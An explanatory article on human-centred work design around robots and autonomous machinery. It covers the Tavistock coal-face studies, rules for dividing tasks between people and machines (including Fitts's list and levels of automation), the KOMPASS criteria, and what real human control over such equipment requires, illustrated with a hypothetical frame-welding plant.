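# Human-centred design of work organisation with autonomous and automated equipment

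## Work systems, autonomous machines and human-centred design

Human-centred design of work organisation is the practice of planning people's jobs, teams and decision rights together with the machines they will work beside. These machines are physical equipment, such as robots in factories, driverless trucks in mines, cranes in ports, and delivery carts in warehouses and hospitals. Engineers, managers, ergonomists and workers all take part in the design, though rarely with equal influence. The field draws on ergonomics, which fits work to human bodies and minds, and on sociotechnical design, which grew out of British coal mining in the 1950s. Followers of the sociotechnical tradition design the technical and social sides of work together, instead of fitting one to the other afterwards.

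### Terms

A *work system* consists of people and equipment acting together on a task, in a given place and under given organisational conditions. Rock haulage at Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, is one example. The mining company Hancock Iron Ore and the equipment maker Epiroc report that 78 converted driverless trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes there (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). The work system includes these trucks, the people who dispatch and repair them, the roads, and the rules about who may drive on those roads.

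*Work organisation* means the distribution of tasks, decision rights, responsibilities and working time among people. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two British coal faces with the same jobs and cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with a single main task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men formed one group, rotated through the tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

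*Automated equipment* runs a fixed, pre-programmed sequence without continuous human action, as a spot-welding robot does when it follows the same path on every car body. *Autonomous equipment* chooses among actions in response to what it senses, within limits that people set. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) describes a clear example, a concept drill rig that the manufacturer Sandvik unveiled in September 2026. The rig has no cabin, navigates the mine by itself, changes its own drill bits and classifies the people and machines around it. Many machines combine automated and autonomous functions. For example, a driverless truck may follow a surveyed route but brake on its own when its sensors detect an obstacle. *Job autonomy* is a worker's freedom to decide the methods, timing and goals of the work, and it can fall when a company buys a more autonomous machine.

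Moniz and Krings (2016), in *Robots Working with Humans or Humans Working with Robots?*, describe *complex work environments*, in which people, several kinds of machine and information systems depend on one another, and disturbances (unplanned deviations that people or machines must correct) are common. The typical case is a factory that runs computer-controlled machine tools, conveyors, an automated warehouse, sensors and robots side by side. A jammed conveyor in such a factory can leave a robot three stations away without parts.

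### How many machines there are

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Professional service robots are a separate category that includes many of the mobile machines in warehouses. The IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments of these robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, with transport and logistics the largest use.

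The federation uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This definition applies whether or not the arm senses its surroundings. The total of 5 million therefore includes both automated and autonomous equipment, and the share of each cannot be determined from it.

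Thousands of driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock in open-pit mines. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the total at 5,684 in July 2026, with 3,843 in China. That total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so fewer run without a driver. Singh gives 3,832 trucks for July 2025, with 2,090 in China. If both counts followed the same rule, China added about 1,750 trucks in a year and the rest of the world added about 100. Singh also repeats a forecast of nearly 5,000 trucks by 2030, a number the industry had passed before the article appeared.

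Autonomous machines still make up only 4.2% of the trucks, surface drills and loaders in operating mines, according to an undated estimate in the trade publication Mining Technology. Most mining companies therefore have yet to decide how people will work with autonomous fleets.

### The coal-mining studies

Productivity suffered in British coal mines after they introduced major new machinery, and the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London set out to learn why. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published the first study in 1951. *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, by Grote, Waefler and colleagues, summarises the findings. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners, each man able to do several jobs, ran their own part of the seam and were paid according to how much coal the three shifts together mined from it. After mechanisation, larger, highly specialised shift groups took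 over. A deputy, the lowest rank of supervisor, coordinated them, and their pay depended on their own task.

The new arrangement handled problems badly. Trouble in one task disrupted the next, where the men had neither the skill nor any reason to fix the earlier work. Grote and colleagues attribute the lost output mainly to this lack of coordination. But the new machines and new groups were introduced together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them caused the loss.

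The comparison by Trist and colleagues can, up to a point, because both coal faces used the same technique. Miners on a longwall work a long straight face of coal in a daily cycle of three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal by machine, others drill it and blast it loose, fillers shovel it on to a conveyor and prop up the roof, and pullers move the conveyor forward for the next cut. Each group has to work with the face as the previous group left it.

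On the face with 14 groups, which Trist and colleagues term "conventional", cuttermen earned by the yard and left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and set their props with little thought for the pullers. The men spent 32% of their time at the face on work outside the main cycle, and 25 points of that was work that one group had made for another. Nobody minded much, since management paid for the extra work. On the "composite" face, with its single group, such work took up less than 1% of the time. The other measurements point the same way:

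| | Conventional (14 groups) | Composite (one group) |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Items in the pay settlement | 170 | 7 |

The last row helps explain how the supervisors' work changed. Deputies on the conventional face spent their days dealing with emergencies and haggling over the price list. On the composite face, some felt at first that they had no job left, until they turned to safety and to getting supplies to the face on time.

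The comparison covers one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. They based the output percentages on their own estimates of what each face could have yielded (4.5 tons per man-shift on the conventional face, 5.6 on the composite), because the seams differed and the conventional face had worse haulage. The composite team had also selected its own members, which may explain part of its lead.

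Trist and colleagues removed some of that doubt with a second comparison, between the composite face and a neighbouring face in the same pit, where another self-selected team worked with the same technology, haulage and pay agreement. Members of the neighbouring team mostly kept to one main task each, while those on the composite face rotated. In every period, the rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. It lost 8% of shifts to absence, compared with 10% for the other team, and its absence rate held steady when the work grew heavier, while the other team's rose. The machinery cannot explain these differences, though they are small and come from only two teams.

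Grote and colleagues draw three principles from the Tavistock work, and find them in the many later versions of sociotechnical design. First, work systems are *open*, so they constantly face problems from outside, such as a shortage of empty coal tubs, as well as from their own workings. Second, they contain *two subsystems*, one technical and one social, which follow different rules. For example, a conveyor belt breaks under load, while a filler paid by the ton leaves the props crooked. Third, designers should aim for *joint optimisation*, the best result for the two subsystems together. The main sign of success is that the system handles the unexpected competently. Without joint optimisation, the conventional face ran at 78% of its potential, even though every group there had a task, a rate and a reason to work hard.

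*The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems* (Trist, 1981) later widened the claim to three levels of analysis: the primary work system, the whole organisation and society at large. The coal-face figures concern the lowest level, the primary work system.

### Two objections

Critics have long complained that sociotechnical designers decide in advance on the self-regulating team, a group that divides and controls its own work. Trist argued that such a group can control more kinds of disturbance than individuals who each answer to an outside supervisor, and work at the coal faces fits that argument well enough. But workers invited to design their own jobs have little say if the consultant will accept only one design. Grote and colleagues try to meet this objection by giving participants criteria for judging a design and leaving the solution open.

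The other complaint is that design is not "joint" in practice, because engineers choose the technology first and the organisation of work has to fit around it. In both Tavistock comparisons, the organisation varied, but nobody altered a cutter or a conveyor to suit the men. The coal faces are therefore good evidence that one technology permits several forms of organisation, but rather poor evidence about designing both at once.

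The habit comes partly from theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Grote and colleagues quote, at first treated technology as the cause of organisational structure, but later acknowledged that structure and the interests of top management also shape equipment. Grote and colleagues respond by making the division of tasks between people and machines part of the design problem. They apply a principle of complementary allocation, which holds that people and machines together should achieve what neither could alone. Organisational requirements can then shape the equipment, as well as the other way round.

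### What "human-centred" requires

ISO 6385:2016 is one of two international standards that set out what human-centred design means in practice. It covers whole work systems. Designers who follow it treat people as the main factor from the first phase onwards and involve workers in the design. They decide which functions go to people and which to equipment before they work out the details of either. People's tasks should form a recognisable whole, draw on a variety of skills, allow some control over order and pace, provide useful feedback and offer a chance to learn. They should neither overload people nor leave them with too little to do. Work at the composite coal face already had most of these features.

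ISO 9241-210:2019 has a narrower scope, covering only interactive systems. For physical equipment, these are the screens, controls and software through which people interact with a machine. In its method, a team with mixed expertise studies the users, their tasks and their surroundings, specifies what the users need, produces a design and evaluates it from the users' perspective. The team repeats these steps until the design meets the users' needs, and users take part throughout.

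A display can be human-centred even when the job of using it is not. A supplier could complete the whole design cycle in ISO 9241-210 and produce a fault display that operators find quick and clear, for a job in which they do nothing except look at it. Only ISO 6385 directly addresses the design of the job. Both standards record expert consensus on good practice, and a certificate of compliance is not evidence that the jobs in a particular plant turned out well.

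### One robot, two jobs

Moniz and Krings apply the argument from organisational choice to robots. They hold that a robotic system does not necessarily determine the work organisation around it, and that the same robot may be used under two different models. In one, skilled operators intervene in the process and control it from a higher level, fine-tuning programs, checking quality and doing basic maintenance. In the other, people with basic training watch the process run and have so few ways to influence it that their workplaces can become irrelevant. Moniz and Krings think the skilled model occurs in only a few cases.

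Experts interviewed by Moniz and Krings say that companies choose among the organisational options before they adopt a technical system, which can then restrict how the organisation develops. A difficult and sometimes hostile period of adjustment often follows. The machine constrains the work partly because the company bought it to suit its existing organisation. Moniz and Krings consider it very likely that a plant will keep its existing production model after the robots arrive. Robot makers usually develop their products around the needs of a system programmer and often neglect the operator's point of view. They sell technical solutions and leave customers to work out the organisational ones.

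It is hard to say how often all this happens, because the thesis rests on expert interviews and several decades of industrial sociology, including the dispute over whether machines deskill workers, and not on a count of plants. Moniz and Krings themselves ask for more evidence from the shop floor. The coal faces lend the thesis some support, since work there was organised in two different ways around the same technology. But the Tavistock figures cannot show whether a modern robot cell leaves as much room for choice as a coal face where men still shovelled by hand.

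### An example plant

A hypothetical plant that welds steel frames, with invented figures, illustrates the choice. Ten driverless vehicles carry parts between a store, two robot cells and a dispatch bay. Six people work each eight-hour shift: four operators, a maintenance technician and a shift leader. On average, a vehicle runs for an hour before it stops because a pallet blocks its way or it has lost its position. Someone then needs four minutes to get it moving again. Each robot cell stops twice a shift, for fifteen minutes each time.

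That comes to about 75 vehicle stops and four cell stops per shift, or roughly six hours of work. The equipment does not determine who does this work. The four operators could clear the stops themselves, look for the causes and adjust the routes and welding programs so that fewer occur. Alternatively, they could watch a screen and call the technician, who would spend most of the shift walking from one vehicle to the next.

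Suppose the plant's managers, to get a better price, sign a service contract that lets only the technician and the supplier's staff open the fault menus. The contract then limits the operators' job to watching the screen, even though the vehicles won't be delivered for another six months.

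## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Task allocation, also called function allocation, means deciding which tasks go to people, which go to machines and which they share. A service contract that closes the fault menus to operators allocates tasks, even if nobody at the plant describes it that way. The frame-welding plant must similarly decide who or what handles dispatching, which involves choosing a vehicle, a time and a route for every load.

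Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plant moves 240 loads in an eight-hour shift. The choice is routine for 224 of them and takes a person one minute each. The other 16 are exceptions, such as a rush order or a damaged frame that has to go back, and take three minutes each. An operator costs €40 an hour. Basic dispatching software would handle the routine loads for €90 a shift, and an extra module would resolve 12 of the 16 exceptions for another €60.

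### Four rules

Grote and colleagues contrast their own rule, complementary allocation, with three others that designers of automated work often follow.

A designer who allocates tasks by *lowest cost* compares only the costs of people and machines, and gives each task to whichever is cheaper. Routine dispatching takes about €149 of labour per shift, so the plant buys the software. The extra module for handling exceptions would save only 36 minutes, or €24, so the operators keep that task. The result, which nobody intended, is that they are interrupted briefly 16 times per shift, each time about a load they have had nothing to do with until then. The calculation also leaves out know-how, because it is hard to price.

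Under the *leftover* rule, the designer automates everything engineers are able to automate and gives people the rest. The rule rests on a belief that machines make a process safe and efficient while people make mistakes. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls automating as much as possible the predominant engineering viewpoint, and adds that many control engineers see the human as a "mere disturbance" to design out. The plant therefore also buys the module. The system now alerts operators about once every two hours, and only to the four cases it could not handle.

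The *comparison* rule gives each task to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine. Software assigns the vehicles and calculates the routes because it is faster and can keep track of all ten at once. People are better at recognising patterns and exercising judgment, so one operator watches the traffic display for signs of trouble and deals with the exceptions. Grote and colleagues warn that if a machine controls a process because people are too slow to do it, a person may also be too slow to supervise the machine in real time.

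With *complementary allocation*, designers treat people and machines as different in kind and aim to combine people's ability to handle ill-defined problems with machines' ability to handle well-defined ones. They also design the job itself, because people only use their abilities if they have the skill and a reason to. At the plant, the software draws up a plan for all the loads. Every half hour an operator spends two minutes checking it and setting priorities. The operators take turns at this, handle the exceptions and can change a route where vehicles keep getting stuck.

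| Rule | Software's part | Operators' part | Operators' time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 224 routine loads | 16 exceptions | 48 minutes |
| Leftover | 236 loads | The 4 hardest exceptions | 12 minutes |
| Comparison | Vehicles and routes for 224 loads | Watching the display, 16 exceptions | One operator, all shift |
| Complementary | A proposed plan for every load | Priorities, route changes, 16 exceptions | 80 minutes |

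The complementary version takes 32 minutes more than the quickest one. Each vehicle stop takes four minutes to clear, so the operators recover the extra time if their route changes prevent eight of the 75 stops per shift. A designer who counts only the time spent on dispatching will miss this saving, because it appears under a different task. The operators may prevent fewer than eight stops, and they will prevent none if the service contract locks them out of the menus that contain the route settings.

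### Fitts's list

The comparison rule has the longest history of the four. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. It contained 11 statements about the abilities of people and of the machines of the time, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. In shortened form:

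| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
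| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Engineers later called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his co-authors qualified the list, saying that nobody could foresee what future machines would do and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. They warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They also wanted operators to have active roles, because activity keeps people alert and in practice. Using the list to justify a job of watching a display therefore goes against the report's own advice.

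Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a "trap" by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, and argues that human engineering, as Fitts called his field, did not only fit machines to people. From the beginning, it also used training, design and automation to try to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared to.

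### What happens to the remaining tasks

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms work and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They reject the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged, which they and other critics call the substitution myth. Anyone who allocates tasks one by one from a list of human and machine strengths makes this assumption. Human strengths and weaknesses depend partly on the allocation, so a designer cannot look them up in advance. For example, an operator who has dispatched by hand for years knows which bay clogs up on a Friday afternoon. Someone hired two years after the software arrived may never learn this, and then there is no longer a reason to leave exceptions to people.

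Automating a task can affect people who don't work with the machine. Cummings reports that driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, which drivers of ordinary vehicles struggle to cross. Programmers therefore have to build some variation into the trucks' paths.

Comparisons between people and software also depend on what counts as one task. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025), a study of how software designers talk about AI, repeats the case against substitution and points out that designers often divide the work arbitrarily. For example, dispatching could be treated as one task or five, and software might perform better than people on the whole but worse on two of the five parts.

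Dekker and Woods propose asking how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou find this approach hard to use because it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function, and it would be hard to disprove by observation. Lintern, whom they cite, doubts that engineers will listen to anyone who abandons task allocation.

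They defend the Fitts list by treating it as a scientific theory and judging it by six criteria: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, clarity, simplicity, a good fit to what has happened, and application to new cases. The central regularity, they argue, is that machines take over the functions they perform better than people, and people keep the rest. They find this pattern in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines collect data and do routine control while people diagnose, plan and decide. They concede that some of the list's 11 statements are dated, since computers now reason inductively and recognise faces.

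But a good description of past automation can still be poor advice about future machines. De Winter and Dodou themselves say that the list, as a theory, serves to explain past allocation decisions, not to guide engineers. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which they cite, found that Fitts's list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. The regularity is also rather hard to refute, because "performance" in this account includes precision, power, speed and cost, and almost any machine that a company buys will beat people on at least one of these.

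Critics also see a paradox in comparing people with machines. A designer must describe a task exactly to make the comparison, but an engineer can probably build a machine for any task described that exactly. Fitts reached the same conclusion in 1962. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list includes human strengths that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, such as inductive reasoning. That reply gets weaker as machines acquire these abilities.

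Cummings still compares people with machines, but makes the comparison depend on uncertainty. She builds on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished practised reactions (holding an aircraft level), rule-following (working through an engine-failure procedure) and reasoning from knowledge (deciding to ditch in a river). To these she adds expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under a wide range of conditions. Practised reactions suit automation best, provided the sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty, and people matter more as uncertainty grows.

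Planning a route is mostly rule-following, and a computer usually finds the shortest one. But it may have no information about an accident or bad weather. For this kind of task, Cummings sees a significant opportunity for people and software to do better together than either alone. Her examples of weak computer vision date from 2014, and better sensing has since shifted the boundary between tasks suited to people and tasks suited to machines. But a route planner still can't account for a pallet that someone put down a minute ago until a sensor or a person reports it.

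### A test with a robot arm

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fitts' List Revisited* that robot builders have long divided physical work according to Fitts's list without clear evidence that the division is right. In their experiment, 26 people removed simulated damage from a surface, much as a worker blends out scratches on an aircraft fan blade. Each participant held handlebars on a robot arm and worked over a covered screen that measured force. Pressing the tool on a black patch representing damage made the patch fade, and it faded faster with more force, up to 40 newtons (roughly the weight of four kilograms). Pressing on an undamaged area created new damage.

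The task has two parts, positioning the tool and applying force, which gives four ways to divide it between person and robot. Every participant did five trials of each. When the robot did both parts, the participant watched and pressed a button whenever it strayed from the patch. The researchers had programmed it to stray at fixed points.

| | Person does both | Person positions, robot presses | Robot positions, person presses | Robot does both |
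|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (median seconds) | 110 | 113 | 109 | 91 |
| New damage (median points) | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Usefulness of the system (mean, −2 to 2) | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Effort (median, 0 to 100) | 68.5 | 50.5 | 61 | 13 |
| Frustration (median, 0 to 100) | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
| Felt autonomy (median, 1 to 21) | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

As Mol and colleagues expected, people did better when they positioned the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed. They caused less new damage, found the work less physically demanding and less frustrating, and rated the system as more useful and satisfying, while taking about the same time. Ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between any of the four divisions of the task.

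Participants' sense of autonomy depended heavily on which part of the task they gave up. It fell by two points on the 21-point scale when they handed over the force, and by 14 when they handed over the position. Mol and colleagues suggest that whoever positions the tool directs the task towards its goal, while whoever presses only adjusts the intensity. This would matter for many jobs alongside robots, because two ways of dividing a task can each leave a person with half of it and still feel very different.

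The support for Fitts is weaker than the comparison suggests. None of the 11 statements mentions positioning a tool, so Mol and colleagues had to infer that part from the human advantage in perception and judgment. The robot finished about 20 seconds sooner when it did the whole task, so it was not slow at positioning. The preferred division was no faster or more accurate than working by hand, so by the strict definition of complementary allocation, person and robot together achieved nothing new in performance. The benefit was reduced strain, which may well be worthwhile in a trade that injures people's joints and muscles.

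Mol and colleagues write that the robot working under supervision produced the least new damage. Their results table contradicts this, showing a median of 5,269 points for the supervised robot, 21 when the person positioned the tool and 0 when the person did everything. Some of the supervised robot's damage came from errors the researchers had programmed, so the figure depends on how fast people reached the button as well as how well the robot worked. The error figures also vary widely from person to person.

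Participants were surprisingly accepting of the supervised robot. They ranked that arrangement second even though they felt the least autonomy in it, perhaps because it took so little effort. But they had only worked with the robot for a few minutes, and Mol and colleagues expect that acceptance might fall over long periods of supervision. An operator who supervises a blending robot for eight hours a day might give quite different answers. The participants were also all healthy people aged 22 to 42, 22 of them men, and the autonomy questionnaire was new and had not been fully validated.

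### Levels and stages

The robot arm did either all of a function or none of it. Designers usually have intermediate options, and the 1951 report already sketched some, from fully automatic control to human control with the help of good displays. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank set out a finer scale of ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
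| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

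The complementary design for the plant is at level 5 because the plan runs once an operator has approved it. The comparison design is at level 7 because the display reports every move after it happens. The cost and leftover designs are both at level 9 because the software calls an operator only for exceptions it cannot resolve, but one results in 16 calls per shift and the other in four. A level describes how a person and a computer share a decision, but not how often the person is needed, who may change the routes or what else the job includes.

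*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single number for the whole system hides. In the plant, three stages might be highly automated, with sensors tracking vehicles and batteries, software predicting which robot cell will run short of parts, and vehicles driving themselves, while an operator still approves which vehicle goes where.

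Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), who adapted the model for software, describe in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* how designers apply it. For each stage, designers consider possible levels of automation, study how each would affect the people involved, and set an upper and a lower limit. They then repeat the process. The main criteria are mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary.

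Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is almost word for word the premise of Dekker and Woods. Parasuraman and colleagues are therefore less naive about substitution than critics of their model might suggest. They disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether a scale helps a designer foresee how automation will change human activity.

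Kaber has questioned how useful stages and levels of automation are in design. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models, which rest on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they report a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simpler or more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Cummings makes the more modest claim, which seems safe, that the levels give engineers a language for discussing competing designs. In a complex work environment, where a blocked aisle, a late delivery and a robot fault may occur together, a designer would be unwise to choose a level from the scale and expect the predicted workload.

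### The KOMPASS criteria

KOMPASS, a Swiss method for complementary design (Wäfler, Grote and colleagues, 2003), gives designers criteria for the whole job as well as for the decision. Grote and colleagues list 18 criteria at three levels and use them in a project that includes the people affected. The questions below apply these criteria to dispatching at the plant.

| Level | Criterion | Question for the plant |
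|---|---|---|
| Human-machine interaction | Process transparency | Can operators see what the vehicles are doing, and why? |
| | Dynamic coupling | Can they choose when, where, how and how closely to attend to the system? |
| | Decision authority | Can they overrule the plan? |
| | Flexibility | Can tasks pass between operator and software as conditions change? |
| Individual task | Task completeness | Does one person plan, carry out and check the work? |
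| | Planning and decision-making | Does the job require thought? |
| | Communication | Does it require cooperation with others? |
| | Learning and development | Do operators get better at something? |
| | Variety | Do the demands differ over the shift? |
| | Transparency of work flow | Do they know where each load comes from and goes? |
| | Influence over working conditions | Can they help to decide how the work is set up? |
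| | Temporal flexibility | Can they put off a task for ten minutes? |
| Work system | Task completeness | Does the team handle transport as a whole? |
| | Independence | Can it absorb a disturbance without help from other departments? |
| | Fit between regulation requirements and opportunities | Do the people who meet a disturbance have the means to correct it? |
| | Polyvalence | Can several people do each job? |
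| | Autonomy of work groups | Does the team make decisions together? |
| | Boundary regulation by superiors | Does the shift leader look after supplies and outside contacts? |

At the human-machine level, the core assumption is that people must be able to control the equipment, so they have to understand, predict and influence it. The criteria for individual tasks come mainly from action theory, a branch of psychology according to which people build competence and motivation by doing complete tasks. At the work-system level, the aim is to correct disturbances at their source before they spread, as the single team at the composite coal face did.

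The leftover design does badly on nearly all the questions about individual tasks, since four calls per shift offer little variety or chance to learn. The service contract fails on the fit between requirements and opportunities, because operators standing next to a stopped vehicle are not allowed to change the setting that would move it.

Černetič and Blatnik (2005) applied the criteria to a problem similar to the plant's in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*. Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters, had introduced a computer system to coordinate deliveries of about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones. The factory made about 90 delivery requests per day, with tight deadlines and little storage space. At the human-machine level, Černetič and Blatnik used five criteria, adding whether people can filter the information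 the machine provides.

For each criterion, evaluators multiplied a weight of 0 to 2 by a score of 1 to 5. On average, they rated individual tasks as very good, the division of functions between people and machines as good and the work system as fairly good. Černetič and Blatnik nevertheless saw the most room for improvement in the division of functions, especially in its flexibility. Their final evaluation was an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software. The people who ordered and moved the parts might have given different scores. The study shows that a factory can use the criteria to find something to improve, but it did not measure whether deliveries or jobs got better afterwards.

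### Interdependence analysis

The KOMPASS criteria help a team judge a design, but they do not specify which signals and controls a shared task needs. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for working these out, starting from the ways people and robots depend on each other. A dependency is *hard* if the work cannot go ahead without help, as when a load is too heavy for the robot alone. It is *soft* if help is optional but useful, such as a warning that it has started to rain.

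The analysis takes the form of a table. Designers break the task into steps and note the knowledge, skills and abilities each step requires. Then they choose who performs it and who might support, and give both a colour. For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow not fully reliable, orange only partly able, and red unable. For the supporter, red means no possible help, orange that help is essential, yellow that it would improve reliability, and green that it would improve efficiency. A blocked vehicle at the plant might look like this:

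| Step | Vehicle performs | Operator supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is in the way | Green: reliable | Red: nothing to add |
| Recognise the obstacle | Yellow: sometimes mistakes loose plastic for a pallet | Yellow: can check the camera image |
| Get past it | Orange: can steer round it only in wide aisles | Orange: must move the pallet elsewhere |
| Choose a new route | Green: finds the shortest | Green: may know that the aisle will clear in a minute |

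A second set of columns would show the operator performing each step with the vehicle in support, so that the team can compare the alternatives. The colours then lead to three kinds of requirements. The operator needs to see the camera image (*observability*), know how long the vehicle will wait before it takes a detour (*predictability*), and be able to tell it to stay where it is (*directability*). If the contract removes directability, the operator cannot use their knowledge of the aisle to guide the vehicle.

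Help can create new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog solves the problem of finding the way, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. Designers can act on this objection to substitution because the table has a place for each new dependency.

Designers using this method still compare abilities to decide who does what. Unlike Fitts, they compare particular people with a particular machine, step by step, and then look for ways to combine the two. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their entry in a 26-team virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Because such a contest ranks whole teams, including their software and their operators' skill, the results cannot isolate what the table contributed.

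### Allocation that shifts during work

A division of tasks that works in quiet periods may fail in busy ones. In *dynamic allocation*, tasks move between people and machines during the work. The idea came partly from frustration with Fitts's list, because many tasks could be done acceptably by either a person or a computer.

At the plant, an operator who is repairing a robot cell cannot also approve the transport plan. The software could switch from level 5 to level 7 during the repair, then switch back. At level 7, it would send vehicles without approval and report what it had done. With four cell stops per shift, dispatching would run without approval for about an hour in total.

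Johnson and colleagues, who worked on such systems for years, say that the main challenge is identifying what to adjust and when. It is also difficult to predict how a change will affect the rest of the system. For example, an operator who comes back from a repair may find three vehicles queuing at one bay and have to work out why the software sent them there.

The trigger for the switch could be the operator's command, an event such as a cell stop, or a measurement of the operator's state. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines physiological and behavioural data to classify mental workload in tasks including simulated surveillance, and uses the result to trigger assistance. De Winter and Dodou are sceptical of such calculations in general. They discuss a system that timed messages to a car driver by estimating workload from age, speed and the curve of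 the road, and question whether the estimate would hold outside a laboratory.

For the plant, a cell stop is probably the better trigger. It needs no sensors on the operators, and they will always know when the switch has happened. A command from the operator would preserve more of the operator's decision authority, but it would demand attention when a robot has just stopped and the operator has least to spare. The plant could combine the two, so that a cell stop hands the plan to the software and any operator can take it back.

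## What counts as human control of an autonomous machine

The word "control" covers at least four powers over a machine, and different people usually hold them. For example, an operator may be able to take the transport plan back from the software but have no say in how fast the vehicles drive or whether the plant uses them at all.

| Kind of control | Example at the frame-welding plant | Who usually holds it |
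|---|---|---|
| Operating the machine | Steering a vehicle round a pallet | The vehicle's software, or a technician in manual mode |
| Stopping it | Pressing the emergency stop | Anyone within reach, a supervisor at a screen, and the vehicle's own safety system |
| Setting its goals and limits | Putting a rush order first; capping the speed near the robot cells | Operators and shift leaders for the goals, engineers and the supplier for the limits |
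| Deciding whether and where to use it | Keeping vehicles out of an aisle where people pack by hand | Managers, within the supplier's specifications and the law |

The ability to stop a machine is the easiest form of control to provide, since it takes only a button, but a person who can only stop a vehicle can prevent a bad movement without being able to choose a better one. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), an emergency stop must be a backup to other protective measures and may not replace them.

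Managers have the broadest control, but they use it rarely and long before anything goes wrong. If they decide that vehicles will share an aisle with packers, they also determine how often vehicles and people will meet there, and nobody on the shift can undo that by pressing a button.

Manufacturers keep a good deal of control after the sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, they set the limits of the safety functions in their own risk assessment and must prevent changes to settings that could create a hazard. Their instructions must specify where a driverless machine is to travel and work. These rules are sensible because an operator in a hurry might otherwise shrink the zone in which a vehicle brakes for people. But a supplier can lock far more than safety requires. The service contract at the plant also locks the route settings, even though routing a vehicle away from a crowded aisle endangers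 nobody.

### Conditions for real control

Formal power over a machine gives people little control if they cannot use it. Under the KOMPASS criteria, people must be able to understand, predict and influence the equipment, and they also need the time, skill and authority to do so on an ordinary working day.

Suppose a vehicle has halted in front of a fire door. The operator *understands* the halt if the display shows that the vehicle mistook a strip of loose plastic for an obstacle, but not if it shows "error 41". The operator can *predict* the next move if they know that the vehicle will wait for a minute and then reverse into the main aisle. They can *influence* it if the vehicle responds to a command to stay put or drive on. The operator also needs time, skill and authority. They must see the message before the minute is up, and have dealt with enough of these halts to recognise plastic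 in a blurred camera image. They must also be allowed to give the command without asking the shift leader first, and without being reprimanded if it loses five minutes of output.

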